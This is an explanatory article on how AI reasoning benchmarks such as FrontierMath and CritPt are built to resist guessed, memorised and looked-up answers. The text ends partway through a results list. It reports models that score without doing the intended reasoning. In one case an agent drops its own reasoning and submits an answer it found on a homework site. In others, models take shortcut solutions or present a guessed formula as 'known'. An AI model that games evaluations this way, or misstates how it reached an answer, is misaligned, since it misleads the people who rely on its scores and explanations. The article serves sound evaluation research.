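# How AI reasoning benchmarks such as FrontierMath resist guessing and memorised answers

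## How a model can score without solving the problem

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI models reason. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions in writing. Each problem has a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. The model works on the problem within the limits set by the rules and submits an answer. A grader, usually a program, gives one point if the submission matches the reference answer and zero otherwise. The score is the percentage of problems that earned a point.

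In the notation of *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an item is a pair $(q, a^*)$, where $q$ is the problem and $a^*$ the reference answer. The model writes a solution $s$, and the grader extracts a final answer $\hat{a}(s)$ from it and awards the point if and only if $\hat{a}(s) \equiv a^*$. (The sign $\equiv$ allows for different ways of writing the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5.) Nothing else in $s$, including the reasoning, affects the score. This method, called final-answer grading, is popular because a computer can compare two numbers almost instantly, whereas judging a page of advanced mathematics takes an expert. A score of 60% means that the model produced the right answer to 60% of the problems. To conclude that it can reason its way through 60% of them, one has to assume that right answers come only from right reasoning.

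### Guessing, recalling and taking a shortcut

A small example is the problem of finding the last digit of $7^{100}$. The intended solution starts with the first four powers of 7, which are 7, 49, 343 and 2401 and end in 7, 9, 3 and 1. The next power ends in 7 again, and the cycle must then repeat, because the last digit of each power depends only on the last digit of the one before. The cycle has length four and 100 is a multiple of four, so the answer is 1.

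A model can also guess. A power of 7 is always odd and never ends in 5, so its last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. The guess probability, written $g$, is the chance that the grader accepts the best informed guess, so here $g$ is 1/4 rather than 1/10. On a benchmark of problems like this one, a model that ruled out the other six digits and then guessed would score about 25% without using the cycle of last digits.

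A model can also recall the answer. This is a stock exercise, and a model whose training text included it with its solution may reproduce the answer, 1. A model with web access can look the answer up even if it has never seen the exercise.

The remaining false route is the shortcut solution, which reaches the correct answer without the reasoning that the problem's author wanted to test. To find the last digit of $7^{100}$, a model that can run code can compute the whole number and read off the digit. Or it can write down the first five powers, find that the last digit has returned to 7, and extend the pattern without working out why it should continue. Ren and colleagues call this "solution hacking", and define it as a correct answer whose solution, at an essential step, replaces the targeted reasoning with a shortcut that does not independently establish the answer. In their example, the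 examiner expects the model to solve a quadratic equation with the quadratic formula, but the model tries one number after another until one fits.

Whether a technique counts as a hack depends on the role it plays in the particular problem. Ren and colleagues stress that trying candidate roots is legitimate where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility. Similarly, the one line of code that computes $7^{100}$ would be a fine answer to a question about programming.

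A change that blocks one of these routes may leave another open. If the problem asks for all 85 digits of $7^{100}$, guessing becomes hopeless, but the line of code still works. If the exponent changes to 103, the answer becomes 3 and a memorised 1 is wrong, but $g$ is still 1/4.

### Contamination

A model can recall or look up an answer instead of working it out if a benchmark's problems or answers have reached it before or during the test. Researchers call this contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the research institute Epoch AI draws on remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other end, it recombines known results and techniques, which can amount to legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a given solution falls.

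The simplest case is an exact copy of a test problem in the training data. Developers can, at least in principle, search for copies and remove them. Soft contamination is harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term for training data that contains "semantic duplicates" of test problems. These are worded differently but have the same logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A worked solution for the last digit of $3^{200}$ would be a semantic duplicate of the problem above. In an example from the paper, the test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists), and the training data includes a differently written function that does the same thing. A filter that looks for matching text will usually miss such a pair.

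A student who had practised on a problem with $3^{200}$ would get credit for solving one with $7^{100}$, so a model that does the same may be learning rather than cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues worry about how far such learning carries over. In their experiments, training on duplicates of some problems often raised scores on the rest of the same benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks. Such a gain is weak evidence of better reasoning in general.

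Search-time contamination happens when a model with web access finds the answer online during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of it. In the mildest, the search results point towards the benchmark's own files or the exam sites it came from. In the next, the model opens a page with the question's exact wording or its source passage, but no answer. In the worst, the page has both the question and the answer. In one example from the paper, a research agent found the answer to a medical question on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own line of reasoning, and submitted that answer.

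Older public tests were exposed to all of this because their problems and answers had been on the web for years. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases. On problems published after its training, the figure was near zero. Completion tests raise some false alarms because the end of a problem is sometimes predictable from its beginning. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that models given 80% of the text exactly completed 6.2% of the problems from a 2026 competition that could not have been in their training data. After allowing for this, a signal specific to the Qwen2.5 models remained. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs that four other small models had been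 trained on parts of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Multiple-choice tests have the added problem that the right answer is among the options. With four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and ruling out one absurd option raises that to a third. A model can also work backwards by checking each option against the conditions in the question. Ren and colleagues don't count elimination as a hack, since the format invites it, but a score earned that way shows that the model can recognise an answer, not that it can derive one. The format can make a test look closer to saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that tests that looked nearly saturated in multiple-choice form left more room for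 improvement when models had to write their own answers, and that the ranking of the models changed.

MedMCQA is a public, fairly old, multiple-choice medical test. Wang and colleagues found that the answers to nearly a quarter of its questions could be retrieved from the web. Removing the answer options doesn't solve every problem. Ren and colleagues found that shortcut solutions were especially common when answers were short and easy to verify, as they are in many free-answer mathematics tests.

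### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built with these weaknesses in mind, on 8 November 2024. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) described it as a set of hundreds of original problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers and Fields Medalists. OpenAI funded the work and has access to a large part of the benchmark. The best models of the time scored above 90% on MATH and GSM8K but under 2% on FrontierMath.

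The problems come in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, written when there were only three, described Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level, with 20%, 40% and 40% of the problems respectively. Epoch has since added Tier 4, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* uses "research-level" only for that tier, describing the hardest Tier 3 problems as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 began as 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. They can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch thought that AI might fail to solve some of them for decades. By May 2026, a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) had solved 23 of the 48 that Epoch had not published.

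The current version of FrontierMath has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, after a June 2026 update in which Epoch corrected many problems and dropped a few. Twelve are public. The other 326 form the private set, which Epoch does not publish and normally uses for the scores it reports.

Besiroglu and colleagues set out FrontierMath's design rules at its launch. Every problem must be new and unpublished. It must have a definite answer that a program can check, either a whole number or another exact mathematical object, such as a matrix or symbolic expression. The answer must also be guess-resistant, or "guessproof" in Epoch's term, meaning that someone who hasn't done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Other mathematicians then check that each problem is correct and unambiguous, rate its difficulty, and look for shortcuts or patterns that would let a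 solver bypass the mathematics, though Besiroglu and colleagues claim only that shortcuts "generally" should not work.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how a test run works. The model gets the problem and may think at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). It submits its answer as a short Python function, which must return the result within 30 seconds. A correct result earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the score depends only on the final answer. In at least one round of Tier 4 tests, Epoch also let models search the web. Epoch's reasons were that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematical papers is a fair part of the work.

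In the public problem "Find the degree 19 polynomial", as it appears in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, the solver has to find a polynomial $p(x)$ of degree 19. The pairs of complex numbers $x$ and $y$ for which $p(x) = p(y)$ form a curve. This curve always contains the line $x = y$, since equal inputs give equal outputs, and for a typical polynomial the rest of it is a single piece. The solver needs a $p$ for which the curve has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. To determine $p$, the problem also requires that it have only odd powers of $x$, real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1, and a coefficient of −19 on $x$. The model submits only the value $p(19)$, not the polynomial.

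The published solution turns the question about pieces of a curve into one about ways of permuting 19 objects. A theorem of Burnside from 1911, with some further work, rules out all but two kinds of polynomial. One kind gives nothing but straight lines, which the problem forbids. The other comes from the Chebyshev polynomial $T_{19}$, a standard object defined by $T_{19}(\cos\theta) = \cos 19\theta$. The extra conditions then force $p(x) = 2\,T_{19}(x/2)$, whose curve has ten pieces, and

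$$p(19) = 1876572071974094803391179.$$

A model will not guess a 25-digit answer, though the answers to the other public samples are shorter, and one has only four digits. It could still reach the 25-digit answer by a shortcut. If it remembers that Chebyshev polynomials tend to behave like this, it can adjust the constants until the conditions hold and compute $p(19)$. It would then score the point without proving that no other polynomial works, although that proof takes up most of the published solution.

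### Devices against the false routes

FrontierMath's four tiers use some of the safeguards below. Others come from newer benchmarks, including two that Epoch now runs under the FrontierMath name.

- Answers that are hard to guess, like the 25-digit number above, work against guessing.
- New problems work against recall from the training data. For First Proof, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took ten questions from their own research that they had never shared publicly.
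- Secrecy works against look-up on the web, and against recall by models trained later. Besides a private set, a benchmark may have a holdout set, whose answers its makers withhold even from a developer that can see the rest.
- Review by experts who look for ways around the mathematics works against shortcut solutions.
- Grading by program works against the vague or nearly right guess that a lenient human reader might let pass.
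- Unsolved problems work against recall and look-up, because at the outset there is no known answer to find. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection, Open Problems, limited to cases where a program can check a proposed solution. Such a program is a verifier, and it need not contain a solution itself. The collection depends on a generator-verifier gap: the solution is hard to find but cheap to check.
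- Required proofs work against guesses and shortcuts, because a bare answer earns nothing. FrontierMath Erdős uses problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

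## Answers that are hard to guess

Suppose a model truly solves a share $s$ of a benchmark's problems and guesses on all the others. It earns a point for every problem it solves, and on each remaining problem it earns a point with probability $g$. Its expected score is therefore

$$s + (1-s)\,g.$$

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a blind guess has $g = 1/4$. If a model scores 40%, then $s + (1-s)/4 = 0.4$, which gives $s = 0.2$. The model solved 20% of the questions, and half of its points came from luck. Solving the formula for $s$ gives a general correction for guessing:

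$$s = \frac{\text{score} - g}{1-g}.$$

The correction is only as good as the value of $g$ that goes into it, and $g$ is often larger than it looks.

### The most likely answer

It is tempting to count the possible answers and set $g$ to one divided by that number. This works only if all the answers look equally likely to someone who has read the problem but hasn't solved it. If some look likelier than others, the best strategy is to pick the likeliest every time, so

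$$g = \max_a P(a \mid q),$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that $a$ is correct, given whatever the guesser can tell from the problem $q$. Take a family of problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If all thousand values are equally common, $g$ is 0.1%. If one problem in five has the answer 0, $g$ is 20%, and the other 999 values offer no protection. (A model has to guess well to get the full 20%. One that spread its guesses in proportion to the probabilities would be right only about 4% of the time.)

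Physics problems often have guessable answers. CritPt is a benchmark of 71 research-style physics challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote for language models. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) note that physics results, especially elegant ones, are often 0, 1/2 or $\pi$, whatever the system or derivation. For instance, some very complex materials share the same topological number (a whole number that classifies a state of matter) although their microscopic details differ. A model that recognises what kind of quantity the problem is about can therefore name a likely value without analysing the system.

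The options in a multiple-choice test can contain clues to the correct answer, even when the question is hidden. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat a majority baseline, which always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test items alone did not seem to explain the result.

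Models that reason at length before answering can do this too. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models, and all of them scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where random guessing gets about 25%. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Sometimes the models relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out absurd ones, or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

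Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, because working out the question from its options takes knowledge and some skill. That seems right as a judgement of the model. But the model still earns the point without seeing the question, so that point should count towards $g$ when interpreting a score.

Adding more options to multiple-choice questions helps less than one would expect. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, researchers trained a small language model to pick the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

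| Test | Chance | Trained guesser, options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from human exams) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which cuts the chance of a correct blind guess from 25% to 10%, yet the trained guesser did slightly better on MMLU-Pro. This is probably because the language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they differ from the correct ones in ways that another model can learn. In the original TruthfulQA, a guesser could do well by looking for the odd one out among the options, so TruthfulQA v2 offers only one right and one wrong answer. The trained guesser still chose correctly five times out of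 six on v2.

The choice of $g$ can greatly change $s$. A model with 50% on MMLU-Pro has an $s$ of 44% if $g$ is 10%, but only 15% if $g$ is 41%. The lower figure is close to a worst case, because a model that sees the question may not use the cues in the options, and the questions it can't solve may be ones whose options contain few cues. However, a single trained guesser finds only some of the cues, so it may be possible to guess even more answers from the options than the table shows.

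The same researchers also tested a small model on the hardest problems in MATH, both with and without a list of answers to choose from. The two sets of results agreed poorly. In about 85% of the disagreements, the model solved the problem with the list but failed it without. Removing the options removes this help, but $g$ then depends on what the problem asks for.

### Repeated tries and penalties

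If a model can try a problem $k$ times, and each try independently has probability $g$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-g)^k.$$

With $g = 1/4$, at least one of four independent guesses is right 68% of the time. With $g = 1\%$, ten guesses give a 9.6% chance of success, and it takes 69 to reach 50%. Extra tries don't help a model that submits the same guess every time. If it submits $k$ different guesses, its chance of success is the sum of their probabilities, which is at most $kg$.

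The formula applies to results reported as "pass@k", which counts a problem as solved if any one of $k$ attempts is correct. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems then in Tier 4. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both, so the second run added two. Even if $g$ had been as high as 1% on each of the 42 problems the first run left unsolved, lucky guesses would have added only 0.4 problems on average, and two or more only about 7% of the time. More likely, GPT-5 Pro could solve some of these problems on some attempts but not on others.

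A benchmark can also make guessing less effective by running each problem several times and giving credit only for consistent success. Zhu and colleagues report the share of problems that a model solves in at least four of five runs, along with the ordinary average. A guesser with an independent 1/4 chance of being right in each run would pass that test 1.6% of the time.

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) gives a more extreme case. A model that guesses at random each time it answers the same five-option question has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. Neither rule stops a model from scoring by repeating one lucky guess.

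Penalising wrong answers can discourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and no answer scores zero, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, $g$, is greater than $c/(1+c)$. On a four-option test with a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scoring in its third batch of problems, in October 2026, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. FrontierMath has no such penalty, and Epoch AI's instructions require a model that has used 660,000 tokens to submit an answer in its next message. Since a model loses nothing by guessing, FrontierMath has to rely on answers that are hard to guess.

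### FrontierMath's one per cent rule

Besiroglu and colleagues set a limit of 1% on $g$, the chance that someone who hasn't done the mathematics guesses the answer. Reviewers judge whether each problem stays below that limit, but nobody has measured how often guesses succeed. A reviewer has to think like a good guesser and consider what someone could infer from the wording about the answer's size, sign and form, and which value they would try first. The instructions name the answer's type, so the guesser doesn't have to work out the format.

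On 300 problems, a model that solved nothing but had the full 1% chance of guessing each answer would get 3 right on average. When FrontierMath launched, models scored below 2%, or fewer than 6 problems in 300, so guessing at that rate could have accounted for about half of a score near 2%. In about one run in twelve, the same model would guess 6 or more correctly. The launch scores were good evidence that models could solve very few of the problems, but small differences between them were weak evidence of which model was better.

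The same $g$ hardly matters at high scores, because a model that solves nearly every problem has few left to guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, and correcting that score for a $g$ of 1% gives an $s$ of 97.98%.

Most FrontierMath answers should also be much harder to guess than the rule demands. Yang-Hui He was one of about thirty people whom Epoch flew to Berkeley in May 2025 to invent problems for Tier 4. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he recalls that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. If all 20-digit numbers were equally likely, a guess would have far less than a one in a billion billion chance of being right.

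### Answer formats

Large integer answers are the simplest way to make $g$ small. There are 9,000 four-digit integers, which is enough to meet the 1% rule easily if they are about equally likely. But a long answer can still be guessable. For example, $10^{20}$ has 21 digits, and a guesser might well try it.

A public Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Ken Ono, which He reproduces, shows how an author can build a long answer out of several results. The solver has to find a prime $\ell_1$ that meets four conditions, a related prime $\ell_2$, and a number $\alpha$ defined as a limit. The next step is to find the minimal polynomial $P_\alpha$, the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has $\alpha$ as a root, and the degree $d$ of the number system generated by all its roots. The answer is

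$$\Omega = \frac{(P_\alpha(\ell_1)+P_\alpha(\ell_2))^{\ell_2-1}}{d},$$

an integer of about seventy digits. The final formula packs all the earlier results into one number, so an error in any of them will normally spoil it.

But a solver who had every ingredient except $d$ would only have to guess $d$, not seventy digits. If $P_\alpha$ had degree 4, for example, $d$ could only be 4, 8, 12 or 24, and in practice a model with algebra software could compute it. The chance of guessing an answer depends on how much of the work the guesser has already done, and FrontierMath's rule covers only someone who hasn't done that work.

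When the answer is a symbolic expression, a guesser has to get both its form and its coefficients right. In CritPt's public example, which is about quantum error detection, the solver has to say how faithfully a circuit prepares a certain quantum state, as a function of the error rate $p$ of its gates. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials in $p$, with nine coefficients such as 16/25 and 253952/50625.

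An expert who read the responses to this problem for Zhu and colleagues found "rampant guessing" among models that could not run code. These models invented the numbers they needed, and the worst of them repeated the question and offered an answer such as 1. Ten models without tools made 150 attempts in total, across three ways of presenting the problem, and none was correct. With a code interpreter, GPT-5 solved it in 13 of 15 attempts.

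When the answer is a matrix or another composite object, a guesser must get several entries right at once. CritPt gives credit only if every component is correct. If the entries were independent, their guess probabilities would multiply, but mathematical objects usually have structure that links their entries. A 3 × 3 matrix of zeros and ones can be filled in 512 ways, so a blind guess has a 0.2% chance of being right. If the problem makes clear that the matrix is symmetric, only 64 options remain and the chance rises to 1.6%, above FrontierMath's limit. A guesser would probably also start with the identity matrix, which is the answer more often than most other matrices.

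Decimals given to several places are hard to guess, just as large integers are. There are 900 three-figure values from 1.00 to 9.99, and each further figure multiplies that count by ten. CritPt compares 12 significant digits by default for exact results. The protection disappears if the grader accepts answers that are only close, as many physics benchmarks do.

FrontierMath collects its answers as Python functions that take no inputs and return a single fixed answer. In CritPt, a model may have to submit a Python function whose output depends on inputs such as temperature or field strength. The grader runs this function on several test cases and compares the results with the expert's. Guessing a single number then fails unless the correct answer is constant. A wrong formula can still pass if it is a good approximation at every tested input, so CritPt's experts choose test cases that cover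 the physically meaningful range and its edges.

Yes/no questions are the hardest to protect, since a single one has a $g$ of at least 1/2. CritPt uses them only in rare cases where the physics calls for them. It then asks several related questions and gives credit only if all the answers are right. If the $n$ questions are independent and nothing hints at the answers, $g$ is $(1/2)^n$. That is 1.6% for six questions and 0.8% for seven, which is below FrontierMath's limit.

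But related questions are rarely independent. If one fact about the system settles all seven, a guesser only has to guess that fact, and $g$ is still 1/2. Lopsided answers also help the guesser. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, $g$ is 8% for seven independent questions, and it takes thirteen to bring it below 1%.

### Choosing what to ask for

The format can't prevent guessing if the quantity is predictable, so CritPt's rules also cover what a problem asks for. Zhu and colleagues use open-ended questions, make the answers hard to find by web search, and state all symbols, conventions and units in the problem so that a program can check the result. Problem writers must choose a physical system and a quantity for which correct and incorrect reasoning lead to different answers. The final answer usually includes at least one non-universal quantity, which depends on the details of the system.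 It should also take a complicated form, such as a decimal with several places, a large integer or an expression that changes with the number of dimensions.

The first step of the quantum error problem shows why the choice of quantity matters. The circuit has two gates that can fail, each with probability $p$. A natural guess for the chance that the state comes out right is $(1-p)^2$, the probability that neither gate fails. But 3 of the 15 possible errors at each gate leave this particular state unchanged, so the correct answer is

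$$\left(1-\tfrac{12}{15}p\right)^2.$$

Someone who knows the general idea but skips the error analysis gets the wrong formula and no point. If the problem had asked only for the chance of success with perfect gates, they would have got the correct answer, 1, without that analysis.

CritPt's coordinators and authors typically revise a problem three or more times, and up to ten times in very complex cases. During revision, physicists and AI researchers read models' responses together and look for loopholes. The rules still leave room for judgement; for example, the rule about non-universal quantities includes the word "usually".

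### How tolerance brings guessing back

Two correct calculations can differ slightly because of rounding, so a grader that compares decimals often allows some error. A common rule accepts a submission $\hat{y}$ if

$$|\hat{y} - y^*| \le t\,|y^*|,$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer and $t$ is the tolerance. From a guesser's point of view, $\hat{y}$ earns the point whenever the reference answer lies anywhere between $\hat{y}/(1+t)$ and $\hat{y}/(1-t)$.

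Suppose the guesser knows the answer to within a factor of ten, for example that it is between 1 and 10. Suppose also that answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 1 to 2 is as likely as the range from 2 to 4. On that scale the whole range has length $\ln 10$, and one guess covers a stretch of length $\ln\frac{1+t}{1-t}$. The number of answers that the grader can tell apart is therefore about

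$$N = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln\frac{1+t}{1-t}}.$$

With a tolerance of 5%, $N$ is only about 23 and $g$ is about 4.3%. Even if the reference answer has ten decimal places, guessing it is about as hard as guessing the answer to a 23-option multiple-choice question.

| Tolerance | Distinguishable answers within a factor of ten | $g$ | $g$ if the answer is known within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 4.3% | 14% |
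| 2% | 58 | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 115 | 0.87% | 2.9% |
| 0.5% | 230 | 0.43% | 1.4% |
| 0.2% | 576 | 0.17% | 0.58% |

The last column is often more realistic, because a rough estimate can put many physical quantities within a factor of two. With a tolerance of 1%, $g$ is then nearly three times FrontierMath's limit.

That is the tolerance in *ABench-Physics* (2025), a benchmark of physics problems with numerical answers. For 100 of its problems, the benchmark also generates versions with different numbers, and a model must solve every version to get credit. This works well against guessed numbers but less well against guessed formulas. If a model has the right formula except for a constant factor, and guesses that the factor is 1/2, it will be right on all the versions or wrong on all of them.

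A tolerance is most likely to reward a guess when the correct answer is close to an obvious value. In CritPt's quantum error problem, the correct formula gives about 0.99993 at an error rate of 1%. If the problem had asked for that number with a tolerance of 1%, the answer 1, which some models guessed, would have been marked correct. The problem asks for the whole formula, so that guess was marked wrong. CritPt does allow tolerances on other problems, where experts set them generously to suit the sensitivity of each calculation.

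A tolerance can be too tight or too loose. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, sets its tolerances by experiment. It randomly changed the decimal inputs of each problem by up to 0.05%, recorded how much the answer changed, and added an allowance for rounding. It then used the tightest of five tolerances, from 0.2% to 5%, that covered nearly all of the variation. For most types of problem, this was 1%.

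They then tested which mistakes these tolerances would accept. For each of 97 typical mistakes, they computed the wrong answer with 500 sets of inputs and counted how often the grader rejected it. The grader rejected large mistakes but often accepted small ones. One group of problems follows TG-51, a protocol for calibrating radiotherapy beams, and has a tolerance of 0.5%. The protocol requires corrections for the polarity of the detector's voltage and for the instrument that reads the detector, but in the level-3 problems the grader never rejected a calculation that left out either one.

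## Right answers found by search, pattern or fitting

Long answers keep the guess probability $g$ low for someone who has done none of the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes an indirect test. Epoch picked ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 that no model had solved in any run, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. If each had had an independent 1% chance of a lucky hit, about ten would have succeeded, and the chance of no hits at all would have been about 1 in 23,000. (Attempts by one model aren't fully independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

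A model that does part of the mathematics has a much better chance of finding the right answer than one that only guesses. It may narrow the candidates to a handful and test them with code, or compute a few small cases and extend the pattern. It may also recall a formula that looks right, or assume a step that the problem's author had to prove. Long answers don't prevent this, because the model only has to guess a formula or where to search, and a computer can then calculate the digits.

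### Six consecutive primes

Ren and colleagues describe a problem that gives a 32-digit number $N$ and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is $N$. (Consecutive primes have no other prime between them, like 7, 11 and 13.) Because $N$ has 32 digits, the primes must lie between about 147,000 and 215,000. That range contains more than 5,000 runs of six consecutive primes, so a random pick would succeed less than 0.02% of the time, well below FrontierMath's 1% limit.

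The model in the example started with a sixth root. Six primes that lie close together must all be near

$$N^{1/6} \approx 200162.3.$$

It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one product equalled $N$. Only seven of the 35 odd numbers in that range are prime: 200131, 200153, 200159, 200171, 200177, 200183 and 200191. They contain just two runs of six consecutive primes, the first averaging 200,162.3 and the second 200,172.3, so the right run is clear even before the multiplication.

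Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a local search replaced the number theory the problem was supposed to test. The answer is still certain, because every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so if these six primes multiply to $N$, no other six can.

Search works on many counting problems too. One problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, is to count the ordered triples of positive integers $(a,b,c)$, each at most $3^6$, for which $a^3+b^3+c^3$ is a multiple of $3^7$. There are 885,735 such triples. Finding that number by hand requires careful casework, but a short program can run through the 531,441 pairs $(a,b)$ and look up how many values of $c$ complete each one. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* calls the problem easy with a Python script and much harder without. Grok 4, a model from xAI, got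 it right in 2 of 100 attempts.

School competitions ban computers, but FrontierMath problems have to stay hard for a solver that can use Python. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model also has libraries for algebra, graphs and high-precision arithmetic.

### Patterns and remembered formulas

The search for the primes ended in a conclusive check, but other shortcuts leave the answer unproved. In another case from Ren and colleagues, the problem asked for a formula for a sequence defined by a self-referential rule. The model listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessed that the $n$th term is $\lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$ ($n\alpha$ rounded down). It chose the golden ratio, about 1.618, for $\alpha$ because that value fitted these terms.

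But those six terms fit every $\alpha$ from 1.6 up to 5/3. The sequences for $\alpha = 1.6$ and the golden ratio first differ at the thirteenth term. The model also used the fact that the tenth term is 16, which is true of both sequences. The golden ratio is the natural guess for anyone who has seen similar sequences, and the model relied on that experience when it should have derived the value.

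A model may also present a guess as a known result. Asked for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, one model stated that for $n = 2m$ points the maximum "is known to be" $2m^2-2m+2$. It checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points and substituted $m = 519$, which gives 537,686. It gave no argument that a longer tour was impossible. On a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length, a model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the shape is a parabola, and received full credit after adding two lines of justification.

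A random guess is very unlikely to be 537,686. Guessing a quadratic formula that fits three small cases takes much less luck, since there are far fewer plausible formulas than six-digit numbers.

### How often models take shortcuts

To measure this, Ren and colleagues needed a way to tell a shortcut from an unusual but honest solution. For each problem they consider the ability that it targets and the set of methods that experts would accept as using that ability, which can include methods other than the official solution. They then ask three questions:

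1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is supposed to test? Guessing some incidental value along the way doesn't count.
2. Does it bypass the targeted ability, or just use that ability in an unexpected way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

A chemistry problem illustrates the third question. The task was to find a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it gives 81%, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the obvious alternatives, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). In a clean solution to a similar problem, the model first turned the data into an equation for the unknown masses, then tried iron, checked all the conditions and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

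Ren and colleagues say that the six-primes solution fails all three tests. It is hard to accept that it fails the third, because a matching product does establish the answer. The case against the solution therefore depends on the claim that the problem was meant to test something other than search.

They sort shortcuts into five types, with a sixth category for the rest. The table gives each type's share of the shortcuts their automatic judge found in each subject.

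| Type | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | Writes down a likely formula, then fits or checks its constants | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a likely answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
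| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

The shares are rough, because when an earlier version of the judge and a human expert both found a shortcut, they agreed on its type less than half the time. Still, searches and extended patterns together make up only about a quarter of the shortcuts in mathematics, and most of the rest seem to rely on memory.

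The researchers tested the judge against expert labels for 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split almost equally between mathematics, physics and chemistry. Twenty-one experts with PhD-level training labelled the solutions blind, one expert to each solution, and later reviewed their own labels. They found shortcuts in 35% of all the solutions and 46% of those in mathematics. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic audit had flagged, so these percentages don't show how often the models normally take shortcuts.

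The judge itself is a panel of the same three language models, which decide by majority vote. They see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labelled solutions to tune the panel and kept 120 to test it. They then ran it on 3,528 solutions by eleven models to harder problems, and on 603 solutions to easy ones. It flagged

- 2.2% of solutions to textbook exercises and easy competition problems,
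- 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems,
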